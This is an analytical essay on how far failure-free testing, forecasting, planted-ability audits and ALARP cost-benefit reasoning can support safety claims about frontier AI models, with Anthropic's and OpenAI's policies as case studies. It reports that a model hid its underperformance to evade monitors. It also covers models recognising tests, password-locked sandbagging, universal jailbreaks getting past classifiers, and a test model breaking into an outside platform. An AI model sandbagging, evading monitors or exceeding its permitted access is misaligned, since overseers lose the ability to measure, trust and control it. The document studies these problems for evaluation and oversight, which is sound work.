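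OpenAI stressed that Astra hid its underperformance in tests where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, which leaves open whether it would do so unprompted. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security limits. It also said that evaluation awareness limits what such results can show, and added a few days after release that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A forum critic went further in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, arguing that a model only pretending to be safe could still pass many of OpenAI's published tests.

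OpenAI's account of the monitoring results also contains a small inability argument. Its researchers saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. They took this as a sign that the model's ability to evade monitors is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because on harder tasks it would have to write its thoughts where the monitors can read them. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the system card, calls OpenAI's claims that the model cannot hide reasoning in this way unjustified.

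The critic's doubt is reasonable because, as with a search for counter-evidence, finding nothing is weak evidence unless the search would probably have found a message if there were one. Before relying on this claim in a safety case, OpenAI could plant hidden messages in ordinary transcripts and count how many its researchers find.

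## What do failed attempts show about an AI model's hidden abilities?

Suppose evaluators ask an AI model 200 times to break into a practice computer, and it fails every time. The zero-failure bound applies here too, with the model's success as the dangerous event, so the 200 failed attempts put an upper bound on its success rate.

### What 200 failures rule out

If a model fails all 200 test attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%. That might be low enough if an attacker gets only one try, but attackers can try again. At a 1.5% success rate, the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row is only about three in ten million.

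The true success rate may be far lower, or zero. If evaluators began by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after 200 failures and no successes they would estimate about a one in six chance that another 1,000 attempts would all fail.

Someone who tries 1,000 times has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once only if the success rate is below one in 100,000 per attempt. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 attempts without a success. The same 1% limit always requires about 300 failed attempts for every attempt expected from attackers. If 100 people each made 1,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 30 million failed attempts to show, at the same confidence, that the chance of any of them succeeding is below 1%.

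Running 300,000 realistic tests would be impractical for most engineers, but evaluators can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once. If each attempt took an hour, 3,000 copies would finish in about four days. At a hypothetical price of $5 an attempt, the test would cost $1.5 million, which a large developer can afford. The attacker's 1,000 attempts would cost only $5,000, so the developer would have to spend 300 times as much as the attacker.

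### Checking the conditions

The 1.5% figure depends on the same conditions as failure-free testing of ordinary software. AI models satisfy some of these more easily than a reactor's shutdown program does, and others much less easily.

| Condition | What is easier with an AI model | What is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Known operational profile | Developers have records of millions of real conversations | Attackers choose inputs that work |
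| Independent trials | Every attempt can start from an identical copy | Attackers learn from their failures |
| Unchanged system | Developers can freeze the model itself | Users add tools, software and further training |
| Reliable oracle | A computer can check some results instantly | Nobody can safely check others |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | Testers can copy real conversations | Models can often recognise tests |

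Attackers search for phrasings that get a model to help them, whereas a plant's pressure spikes aren't chosen to make its shutdown program fail. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets a model to write a working attack. Evaluators who try 200 phrasings at random will almost certainly miss it, but once somebody finds it and posts it online, everyone's chance of success is much higher than one in a million.

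Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five AI models, then had another model reword the questions without trying to trick the five models. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, roughly once in a million tries. For one of the 25 rewordings of that question, the rate was 19%. Asking the same question many times also exposed more harmful answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, but to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

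Those experiments measured how reliably models refuse, not what they can do. But wording also affects how well models perform tasks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The closest thing AI developers have to an operational profile comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast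 for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

This works for ordinary use, but less well for rare disasters. Even if a million simulated conversations produced no disaster, there could still be up to about 3,000 disasters in every billion real ones. Williams and colleagues say that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in such a simulation. Old conversations also can't show what people will try once a model has new abilities.

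Evaluators can easily make trials independent by starting each one from a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the last, but they can still miscount them. Suppose the 200 attempts were ten tries at each of 20 challenges, and the model either can do a challenge or can't. The ten tries at each challenge then count as one trial, so the evaluators have 20 trials instead of 200 and can conclude only that the model could do fewer than about 14% of such challenges. Real attackers' attempts aren't independent either. A person who reads the error message from one failed attack can improve the next, so 1,000 attempts by a persistent attacker may be far more likely to succeed than 1,000 fresh starts.

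Even if a developer leaves a model's *weights* (the numbers set by training) unchanged, users can improve what the model does, and they can change the weights themselves if the developer has published them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompts, software that organises long tasks, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and better training data. It estimates that, for most of the improvements, the developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in the original training to get the same gain, and for some more than 20 times. Further training typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. The review did no new experiments, and its examples date from 2023 or earlier, but it explains why a little spending after release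 can make a pre-release test out of date.

How reliably the oracle can tell success from failure depends on the task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model either produces the hidden string or doesn't. If it gives advice about a dangerous chemical, following the advice to check it could be dangerous. Evaluators often use another AI model as the judge, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge misses half of all successes, 200 recorded failures limit the true success rate to 3%, not 1.5%. A model that completes nine steps out of ten also counts as failing, although a person might be able to do the tenth.

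Finally, the system has to behave the same way in the test as in use. Ordinary software usually does, unless someone has programmed it not to. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. An AI model might behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. When Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked which came from tests, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts in each set and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signals of all six models studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

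### The limit applies to one method

Failed attempts with one elicitation method put an upper bound on the model's chance of success per attempt with that method, but not with any other. The safety claim is about the highest chance of success among all the methods that attackers might use. For example, running GPT-6.2 Astra more often on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup would have measured its 70% score more precisely, but would not have revealed the 100% it reached in the adapted setup.

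*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that academic research often makes claims about a model's abilities without explaining how the researchers elicited them, and that such claims describe only the configuration tested. The paper cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation method affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version.

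More attempts with the same method therefore stop being useful quite early. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that attackers will find a method that works one time in five. Anyone who made 1,000 attempts with that method would almost certainly succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is at least 5%. It stays at least that high even if the evaluators' own method fails 300,000 times. After the first few hundred failures, they would do better to spend the money on finding other methods.

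### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only success or failure loses information, because some failures come closer to success than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict events too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer would show the dangerous behaviour. This probability can be one in a million even if every answer the evaluators have seen was harmless. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, evaluators can calculate the probability directly from the model, without generating any answers.

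They then convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. When they plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, the points lie roughly on a straight line. They extend the line to the much larger number of prompts the model will receive after release.

In an invented example, the best of 100 prompts elicits a hidden ability with probability 10^-6, and the best of 1,000 does so with probability 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 prompts would work about one time in 500, the best of 100,000 one time in 60, and the best of a million one time in 15. An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have seen only failures.

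Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

The line is useful only if the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues assumed this, and also that attackers don't adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about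 60 times too low. They show that the forecast can fail badly when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kinds. An attacker who invents a new kind of attack supplies such a prompt.

Other researchers have made the measurements more efficient or more realistic. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues altered the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each one to correct for the alteration. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling.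 Their method requires access to the model's weights.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need no such access and used as few as 200 evaluations to study behaviour that wastes computing power, such as extremely long answers. But they generate their prompts artificially and warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the related problem of generating likely examples of a rare behaviour when ordinary sampling would take too long to find one.

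All these methods work only if evaluators know what a dangerous output looks like and can measure some chance of it. They therefore suit a recipe that experts already know much better than a long hacking operation. If a model always gets stuck at the third of 100 steps, its chance of finishing is too small to measure, and evaluators learn little from its failures about how far it would get with better tools. Forecasting can estimate how a model would respond to more prompts, but not how it would perform with a better elicitation method.

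### Planting abilities to grade the search

Software engineers sometimes plant faults in a program to measure how well their tests find them. If testers find 16 of 20 planted faults, they catch about 80% of faults of that kind. If they also find eight real faults, the program probably had about ten. Evaluators who have found no hidden ability in an AI model can't use this calculation to estimate how many remain, because zero divided by 80% is zero. But they can use the share of planted abilities they find to judge how strongly a failed search suggests that the model has none.

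*CleanScore* (2026) applies this idea to an audit of whether AI models have an advantage on the published form of benchmark questions. The researchers planted an advantage of known size in the data and counted how often the audit detected it. With 200 questions from a set of maths problems and 200 controls, the audit detected a ten-point advantage only 13% of the time. An audit like that could easily miss a real advantage, so they planned a larger one.

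Suppose evaluators plant hidden abilities in ten models, and their elicitation method recovers nine of them. The chance that the method recovers the next one is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%, by the estimate used earlier for a supplier's track record. Because ten models are a small sample, the true recovery rate could be as low as about 61% at 95% confidence.

Suppose they use the method on a new model that they think has a 20% chance of having a hidden ability, and find nothing. If the recovery rate is 83%, they should lower the 20% to 4%. If the method recovers only 30% of abilities that nobody planted, they should lower it only to 15%. The result depends heavily on whether natural abilities are as easy to recover as planted ones.

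Abilities that researchers deliberately hide in a model may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, as Taylor and colleagues warned. Greenblatt and colleagues, who introduced password-locked models, add that a planted lock can be a simple rule that checks for the password, while a natural ability may stay hidden for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. A model without a planted lock may also never show even a poor version of the ability, in which case training that rewards good attempts has nothing to reward.

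In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues also found that models with the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received it afterwards. Their models represent only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so recovering all of those abilities would not show what a model could do with new tools or extensive further training.

A recovery rate may also be high because the planted abilities were easy to find. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that success on such a model reflects the model's weakness rather than the method's strength. The rate may also not carry over between models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that recovered hidden abilities as well as further training did on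 eleven password-locked models. On programming tasks, it worked on models specialised in code but was fragile on a general reasoning model.

Software engineers had the same worry about planted faults, and they could compare them with collections of real ones. In 2005, Andrews reported that faults generated by making small automatic changes to a program resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Just, Jalali and colleagues later found, in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, that tests that detect more artificial faults also tend to detect more real ones, though they also found some inherent limitations. If planted faults are harder to find than real ones, a test will look worse than it is, which is a safe mistake. But planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make an elicitation method look better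 than it is.

AI evaluators can't yet make the same check, because they know of few natural hidden abilities. They could start collecting cases where somebody finds a much better way to run an existing model, as several people did with ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. For each case, they could check whether their usual methods would have found the improvement. A recovery rate from such cases would be more convincing than one from password-locked models, although it would still leave out abilities that nobody has found.

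### What a developer can claim

After the 200 failures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that this version of the model, with these prompts, tools and time limits, succeeds on fewer than 1.5% of attempts at challenges like these. If the evaluators ran the planting experiment, the developer can add that the evaluators' methods recovered nine of ten abilities planted in particular models. A forecast can extend the claim to a larger number of similar prompts.

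The developer can't claim on this evidence alone that the model is unable to break into a computer. The developer would also have to show that no method available to attackers works much better, and that natural hidden abilities are no harder to recover than planted ones. In the example, even if the two kinds were equally hard to recover, the evaluators would still see a 4% chance that the model could break in. If attackers could find whatever the evaluators had missed, the risk would be about four times the 1% limit, and another 300,000 attempts with the same methods would hardly reduce it.

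A second elicitation method could reduce the remaining chance of a hidden ability. If it also recovered 83% of hidden abilities, and its misses were independent of the first method's, finding nothing with both would cut that chance to about 0.7%. But two methods that do well on password-locked models could easily miss the same natural ability, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed on the same inputs.

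## Can ALARP reasoning decide what to do about an AI capability that cannot be ruled out?

A developer who still sees a 4% chance that a model has a dangerous ability can pay for more tests, or assume the ability is there and add safeguards. The owner of the chemical vessel faced a similar choice between a test rig and a pressure switch, and chose by comparing their prices with the harm a burst would do. AI developers have no agreed figure for the harm, so they have mostly relied on rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied its rules to an uncertain case in May 2025.

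### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs *capability thresholds*, abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of protections. A model reaches the threshold in question if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it then needs ASL-3 protections. Earlier Claude models had all run under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

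Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stricter level also applies if the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. This resembles ALARP's burden of proof.

The document that Anthropic published with the model, its system card, reports seven tests bearing on ASL-3 for biological weapons.

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4's result |
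|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without the model | Model multiplies their score by 5 or more; up to 2.8 is acceptable | 2.53 |
| Biosecurity experts question the model for three days | Experts' judgement | Substantially more risk in parts of the process, but critical errors |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
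| Virology questions with pictures | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Questions about bioweapons | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing virus DNA that gets past suppliers' checks | A working design that evades several checks | No design both worked and evaded the checks |
| Questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |

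The planning trial came closest to measuring how much the model would help an attacker. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources and averaged 25% on a detailed marking scheme. Another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed and averaged 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, the level at which Anthropic had said the risk would be acceptable, but the company decided it was too close to that level to rule out the capability.

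That was sensible with groups so small. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that is the spread among participants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.75 to 3.6, so the trial couldn't show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. *Claude 4 You*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that no model could have reached the upper limit in this trial, because five times 25% is 125%.

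More participants would have narrowed the range but would not have reduced the doubt about whether a written plan predicts a working weapon. Anthropic calls such trials much weaker proxies for the real situation, in which an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skills that are hard to put into words. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

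Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 protections while it kept evaluating whether they were necessary, and said it might remove them if they weren't. It wanted the protections working before a model definitely needed them, and it wanted to start improving them early. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that went through the same tests, scored 1.70 in the planning trial and didn't need ASL-3.

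The protections covered misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic added *classifiers* to prevent misuse. These are separate language models that read what goes into and comes out of Claude and block a narrow range of harmful information, initially only about biological weapons. Slower monitoring looks for attacks that the classifiers missed, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting ways around the classifiers. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people must approve access to them, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

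Anthropic didn't publish the comparison of cost and risk that an ALARP argument requires, but it did say that the classifiers added only moderate computing costs. If a safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is enormous, ALARP favours adding it without waiting for more tests, just as the vessel's owner should fit a £20,000 pressure switch at once. ALARP would therefore probably have led to the same decision. Under ALARP, Anthropic would also have had to consider whether any further safeguard was worth its cost, which a company that has met its own standard is not obliged to do.

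### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from thresholds of this kind. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the company's tests, describes the third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026. This version puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular risk reports. The first model assessed this way was Claude Mythos Preview, which got top marks on many of the tests and had probably crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but this conclusion rested on judgement, because a test can't measure how far a model's abilities exceed those needed for top marks.

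OpenAI's rules also changed after it underestimated a model. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk.

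In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's new monitoring system had not been running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A rule that adds safeguards only to models judged dangerous fails whenever the judgement is wrong. OpenAI then made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required.

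OpenAI handled the next model, GPT-6 Astra, better. On 18 August it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By 1 September, after further tests, it had concluded that Astra was Critical, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced. OpenAI had been monitoring Astra whenever it used tools since 7 August, so it added this safeguard without waiting for the test results.

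In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any training run of this kind continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for this documentation, because new abilities emerge in complex ways that make it harder to build a safety argument for AI models than for aircraft or power stations. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Research models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

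Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework includes safety cases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found several recurring commitments in developers' policies, including drawing out a model's full abilities during tests and halting development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. None of these commitments requires a developer to compare the cost of a safeguard with the risk it would remove.

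### A smaller claim and a second barrier

Engineers have long dealt with doubtful software by making the safety argument depend less on it, as they did at Sizewell B when they relied more on the hard-wired system. Anthropic similarly stopped claiming that Opus 4 couldn't help someone make a weapon and relied on the classifiers.

The hard-wired system used different technology from the software, whereas Anthropic's classifiers are language models guarding another language model, so the same trick might fool both. A *universal jailbreak* is a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past both the model's own refusals and the classifiers. Suppose a skilled attacker gets past the refusals one time in ten and the classifiers miss one attack in 100. If the two failed independently, one attack in 1,000 would succeed. But if the classifiers miss one in five of the attacks that have fooled the model,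 one attack in 50 would succeed, 20 times as many.

Anthropic tested for this by paying people to find jailbreaks, and it fixed the weaknesses behind the few they found that might have worked. It aims to respond to new jailbreaks within days or weeks. In Bishop's model of software repair, quick fixes keep the total number of accidents low because most failures do no harm. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that extracts one harmless fact, but an attacker who has obtained a full set of instructions still has them after the fix.

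OpenAI's halt order is closer to the cut-off at the supply truck's yard gate, because engineers can time it repeatedly without knowing what the model might do. But someone has to give the order, and OpenAI's monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. A model that needed 20 minutes to do serious damage could finish before anyone ordered the halt.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan) likens AI Safety Levels and Critical Capability Levels to safety integrity levels (SILs). In each scheme, a risk assessment sets a level, which determines how much protection is needed. But engineers derive a SIL from how much risk a particular protective function must remove, whereas an AI Safety Level depends on what the model can do. A SIL also sets a failure probability. AI Safety Level 3 has no such number and instead requires safeguards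 to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that its safeguards meet this standard.

Feakins and colleagues want industry standards for the individual hazards behind each AI level, like the ones carmakers use. These would make companies easier to compare, but they would also risk repeating the weakness of SILs, since a company could carry out every listed measure without knowing how often its safeguards fail.

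### Arguments over safety cases

Feakins and colleagues recommend using ALARP to decide how much of an AI model's risk to accept. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. By that reasoning, an AI company that bases its safety case on a model having done nothing bad before release has left out most of the case.

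Changing how the developer makes the model is a third option, alongside testing and safeguards. ALARP already requires a comparison with every available alternative. In Feakins and colleagues' example, a model learns about weapons from its training text, and there is too much text for the developer to remove all of that knowledge. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, it also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Whoever is responsible for the risk then accepts what remains or pays to reduce it further. The example gives no quantities, though, so it doesn't show when the developer may stop reducing the risk.

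Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who introduced password-locked models, doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that justify high confidence. He would rather they published risk reports. Feakins and colleagues summarise his objection as a concern that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is describing bad ones, which engineers call "paper safety". The Nimrod's safety case was one of these, so Greenblatt's worry is realistic, even if it isn't an objection to the method at its best. Anthropic's risk reports are closer to what he wants, while OpenAI has chosen safety cases.

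The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, argues that the companies' safety frameworks imply a confidence that nobody has justified. The limits in Anthropic's planning trial support this criticism. A trial with fewer than 20 people in the two groups was too small to distinguish 2 from 3, so it couldn't support a limit as precise as 2.8. Anthropic's decision is evidence against the criticism, because the company treated a result on the acceptable side of the limit as inconclusive.

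In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues used Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to assess confidence in an argument that a model can't do serious harm by hacking. They found it difficult to put numbers on that confidence, although the attempt improved the argument. The number matters for an ALARP decision because the value of a safeguard is proportional to the probability that the dangerous ability exists.

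### Putting a price on model errors

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, show how to do the comparison with numbers for a model that does one job. Three of the five researchers list an affiliation with HSE. Their example is an image-recognition model that looks for faults in X-ray pictures of welds. They define *model risk* as the expected cost of acting on the model's outputs:

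model risk = sum of P(state) × P(output given state) × cost

The sum covers every combination of a true state, such as a cracked weld, and an output, such as "no fault". They estimated the middle term from 246 test pictures, then compared the model with a human inspector and with a mixed method in which an inspector checks the welds that the model classifies as seriously faulty. The table gives the expected cost per weld, including repairs and accidents.

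| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration (missing metal) | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Using the inspector is cheapest for every faulty weld, because the model sometimes classifies a faulty weld as sound. Di Francesco and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that inspectors never make mistakes. If the three faults are equally common, the mixed method is best overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

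The last row shows how the method handles an error that never appeared in testing. The model correctly identified all 60 welds with missing metal. Di Francesco and colleagues started by treating its four possible answers as equally likely, so after 60 correct answers they still give it a 1 in 64 chance of passing the next such weld as sound. The resulting failure would cost about £97,500 on average, so that chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each weld. By the same arithmetic, the model would need about 270 correct answers in a row to match the inspector.

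They then calculate the most that further testing could be worth. This is the difference between the expected cost of choosing a method now and the expected cost of choosing after learning the model's exact error rates. For 100 welds with missing metal it comes to £5,107. For sound welds it is zero, because better knowledge of the error rates wouldn't change the choice. They advise safety auditors to check that a company has:

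- worked out which decisions depend on the model and what follows if it is wrong
- looked for sources of error and measured the model's performance as a range, not a single figure
- done an amount of testing in proportion to the consequences
- given named people responsibility for development, independent checks and monitoring
- recorded why the remaining risk is tolerable and why reducing it further would be disproportionate.

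Di Francesco and colleagues say that a company reaches ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth. This leaves out gross disproportion, so a company that followed this rule might stop testing too early. The method also depends on knowing the possible states and what each one costs. A weld in their example has four possible states, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people might do with it, and the largest possible losses have no market price.

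### When the harm could be catastrophic

Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity in an ALARP comparison would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer can refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any measure that makes it less likely, and no cost can be disproportionate to that. The developer would have to adopt every available safeguard, including not releasing the model, so the comparison can only work if the harm is given a finite value.

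In an invented example with a large but finite harm, a developer sees a 4% chance that its model can guide an amateur through a biological attack. If it can, there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses it to kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 0.4 deaths a year, or £800,000 at the earlier value of £2 million a death. Safeguards that stop nine attacks in ten would be worth £720,000 a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the developer could refuse to pay £5 million a year for them. With HSE's factor of ten for high risks to the public, the threshold rises to £7.2 million and the developer must pay.

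Suppose the developer can first try a second elicitation method for £1 million. If it finds nothing, the 4% falls to about 0.7%, on the same assumptions. The safeguards are then worth about £1.3 million a year even with the factor of ten, and the developer may refuse them. On cost alone, testing is the better choice.

ALARP also requires the risk to be tolerable, however much it costs to reduce. In 2001 HSE suggested that an accident that could kill 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. HSE had industrial sites in mind, and there is no agreed way to extend the figure to AI. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be one in a million a year for 10,000 deaths.

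| What the developer does | Chance of the attack each year |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 in 25,000 |
| Adds safeguards | 1 in 250,000 |
| Runs the second test, which finds nothing | 1 in 140,000 |
| Does both | 1 in 1.4 million |

The risk meets the limit only if the developer both tests the model and adds safeguards. A developer who looked only at the cost comparison would test, find nothing and release the model without safeguards, with the risk at seven times the limit.

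The one in 1,000 chance that somebody would use the ability is the weakest number in this example, because there is no record of such attacks from which to estimate it. If the chance were one in 100,000, the developer could release the model with no further work. If it were one in ten, even doing both would leave the risk about 70 times too high. The hoist company had the same problem with its controller, but it could buy a backup brake that made the estimate unimportant. Here, a safeguard that stops nine attacks in ten isn't strong enough to do that.

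### No settled practice

British companies can usually avoid such calculations by following recognised good practice, but little exists for AI developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that, of seven developers, only Anthropic had reported a trial of how much its model helps people plan a biological attack. Feakins and colleagues say that the lack of established standards makes it hard to derive safety requirements for advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have each rewritten or begun to rewrite their main safety policies in 2026.

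The AI companies' policies have common features that could become the basis for good practice, but the companies being judged wrote them. If every developer tested its models in the same inadequate way, matching the others would not show that the testing was adequate. Good practice in HSE's sense also needs a regulator's recognition, which none of these policies appears to have.

### Who bears the risk

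The gross disproportion test is weighted in favour of the people at risk because somebody else pays for their safety. With the hoist, the company pays for the brake and its workers benefit. With an AI model, the possible victims of an attack may never have used the model or heard of the developer, and they may live in a country whose regulators have no power over the developer.

Safeguards also burden people other than the developer. Classifiers sometimes block harmless questions, so a vaccine researcher may lose access to useful answers. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. An ALARP argument could fairly count the remaining inconvenience against a safeguard, much as the Ministry of Defence counted lost military capability. But a developer could count every delayed scientific discovery in the same way and, since nobody can measure those either,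 justify almost any refusal to add a safeguard.

Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers should all help decide how much risk to tolerate. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group also assesses the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. A British factory also makes its own ALARP judgement, but an inspector or a court can overrule it.

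### Releases that nobody can recall

Anthropic could treat its decision on Opus 4 as provisional because it controlled the computers the model ran on and could strengthen or remove the classifiers after release.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the copies, and users can run the model without any classifiers and train away its refusals. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability three months after release, the developer of a hosted model can block it then. A published model might stay in use for five years, giving attackers 20 times as long. So the same 4% doubt justifies spending much more before publishing a model than before hosting one. It may also rule out publication, because the safeguards that work best on a hosted model aren't available.

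Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publication, which is why ASL-3 includes security as well as classifiers. Before publishing a model, the developer's remaining options are to test it more, remove dangerous material from the training data, or keep the weights private.

### Does any regulator apply ALARP to general-purpose models?

No regulator appears to apply ALARP to a general-purpose AI model as such. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act, and neither law uses the ALARP test. The EU Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible,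 a phrase that does not mention cost.

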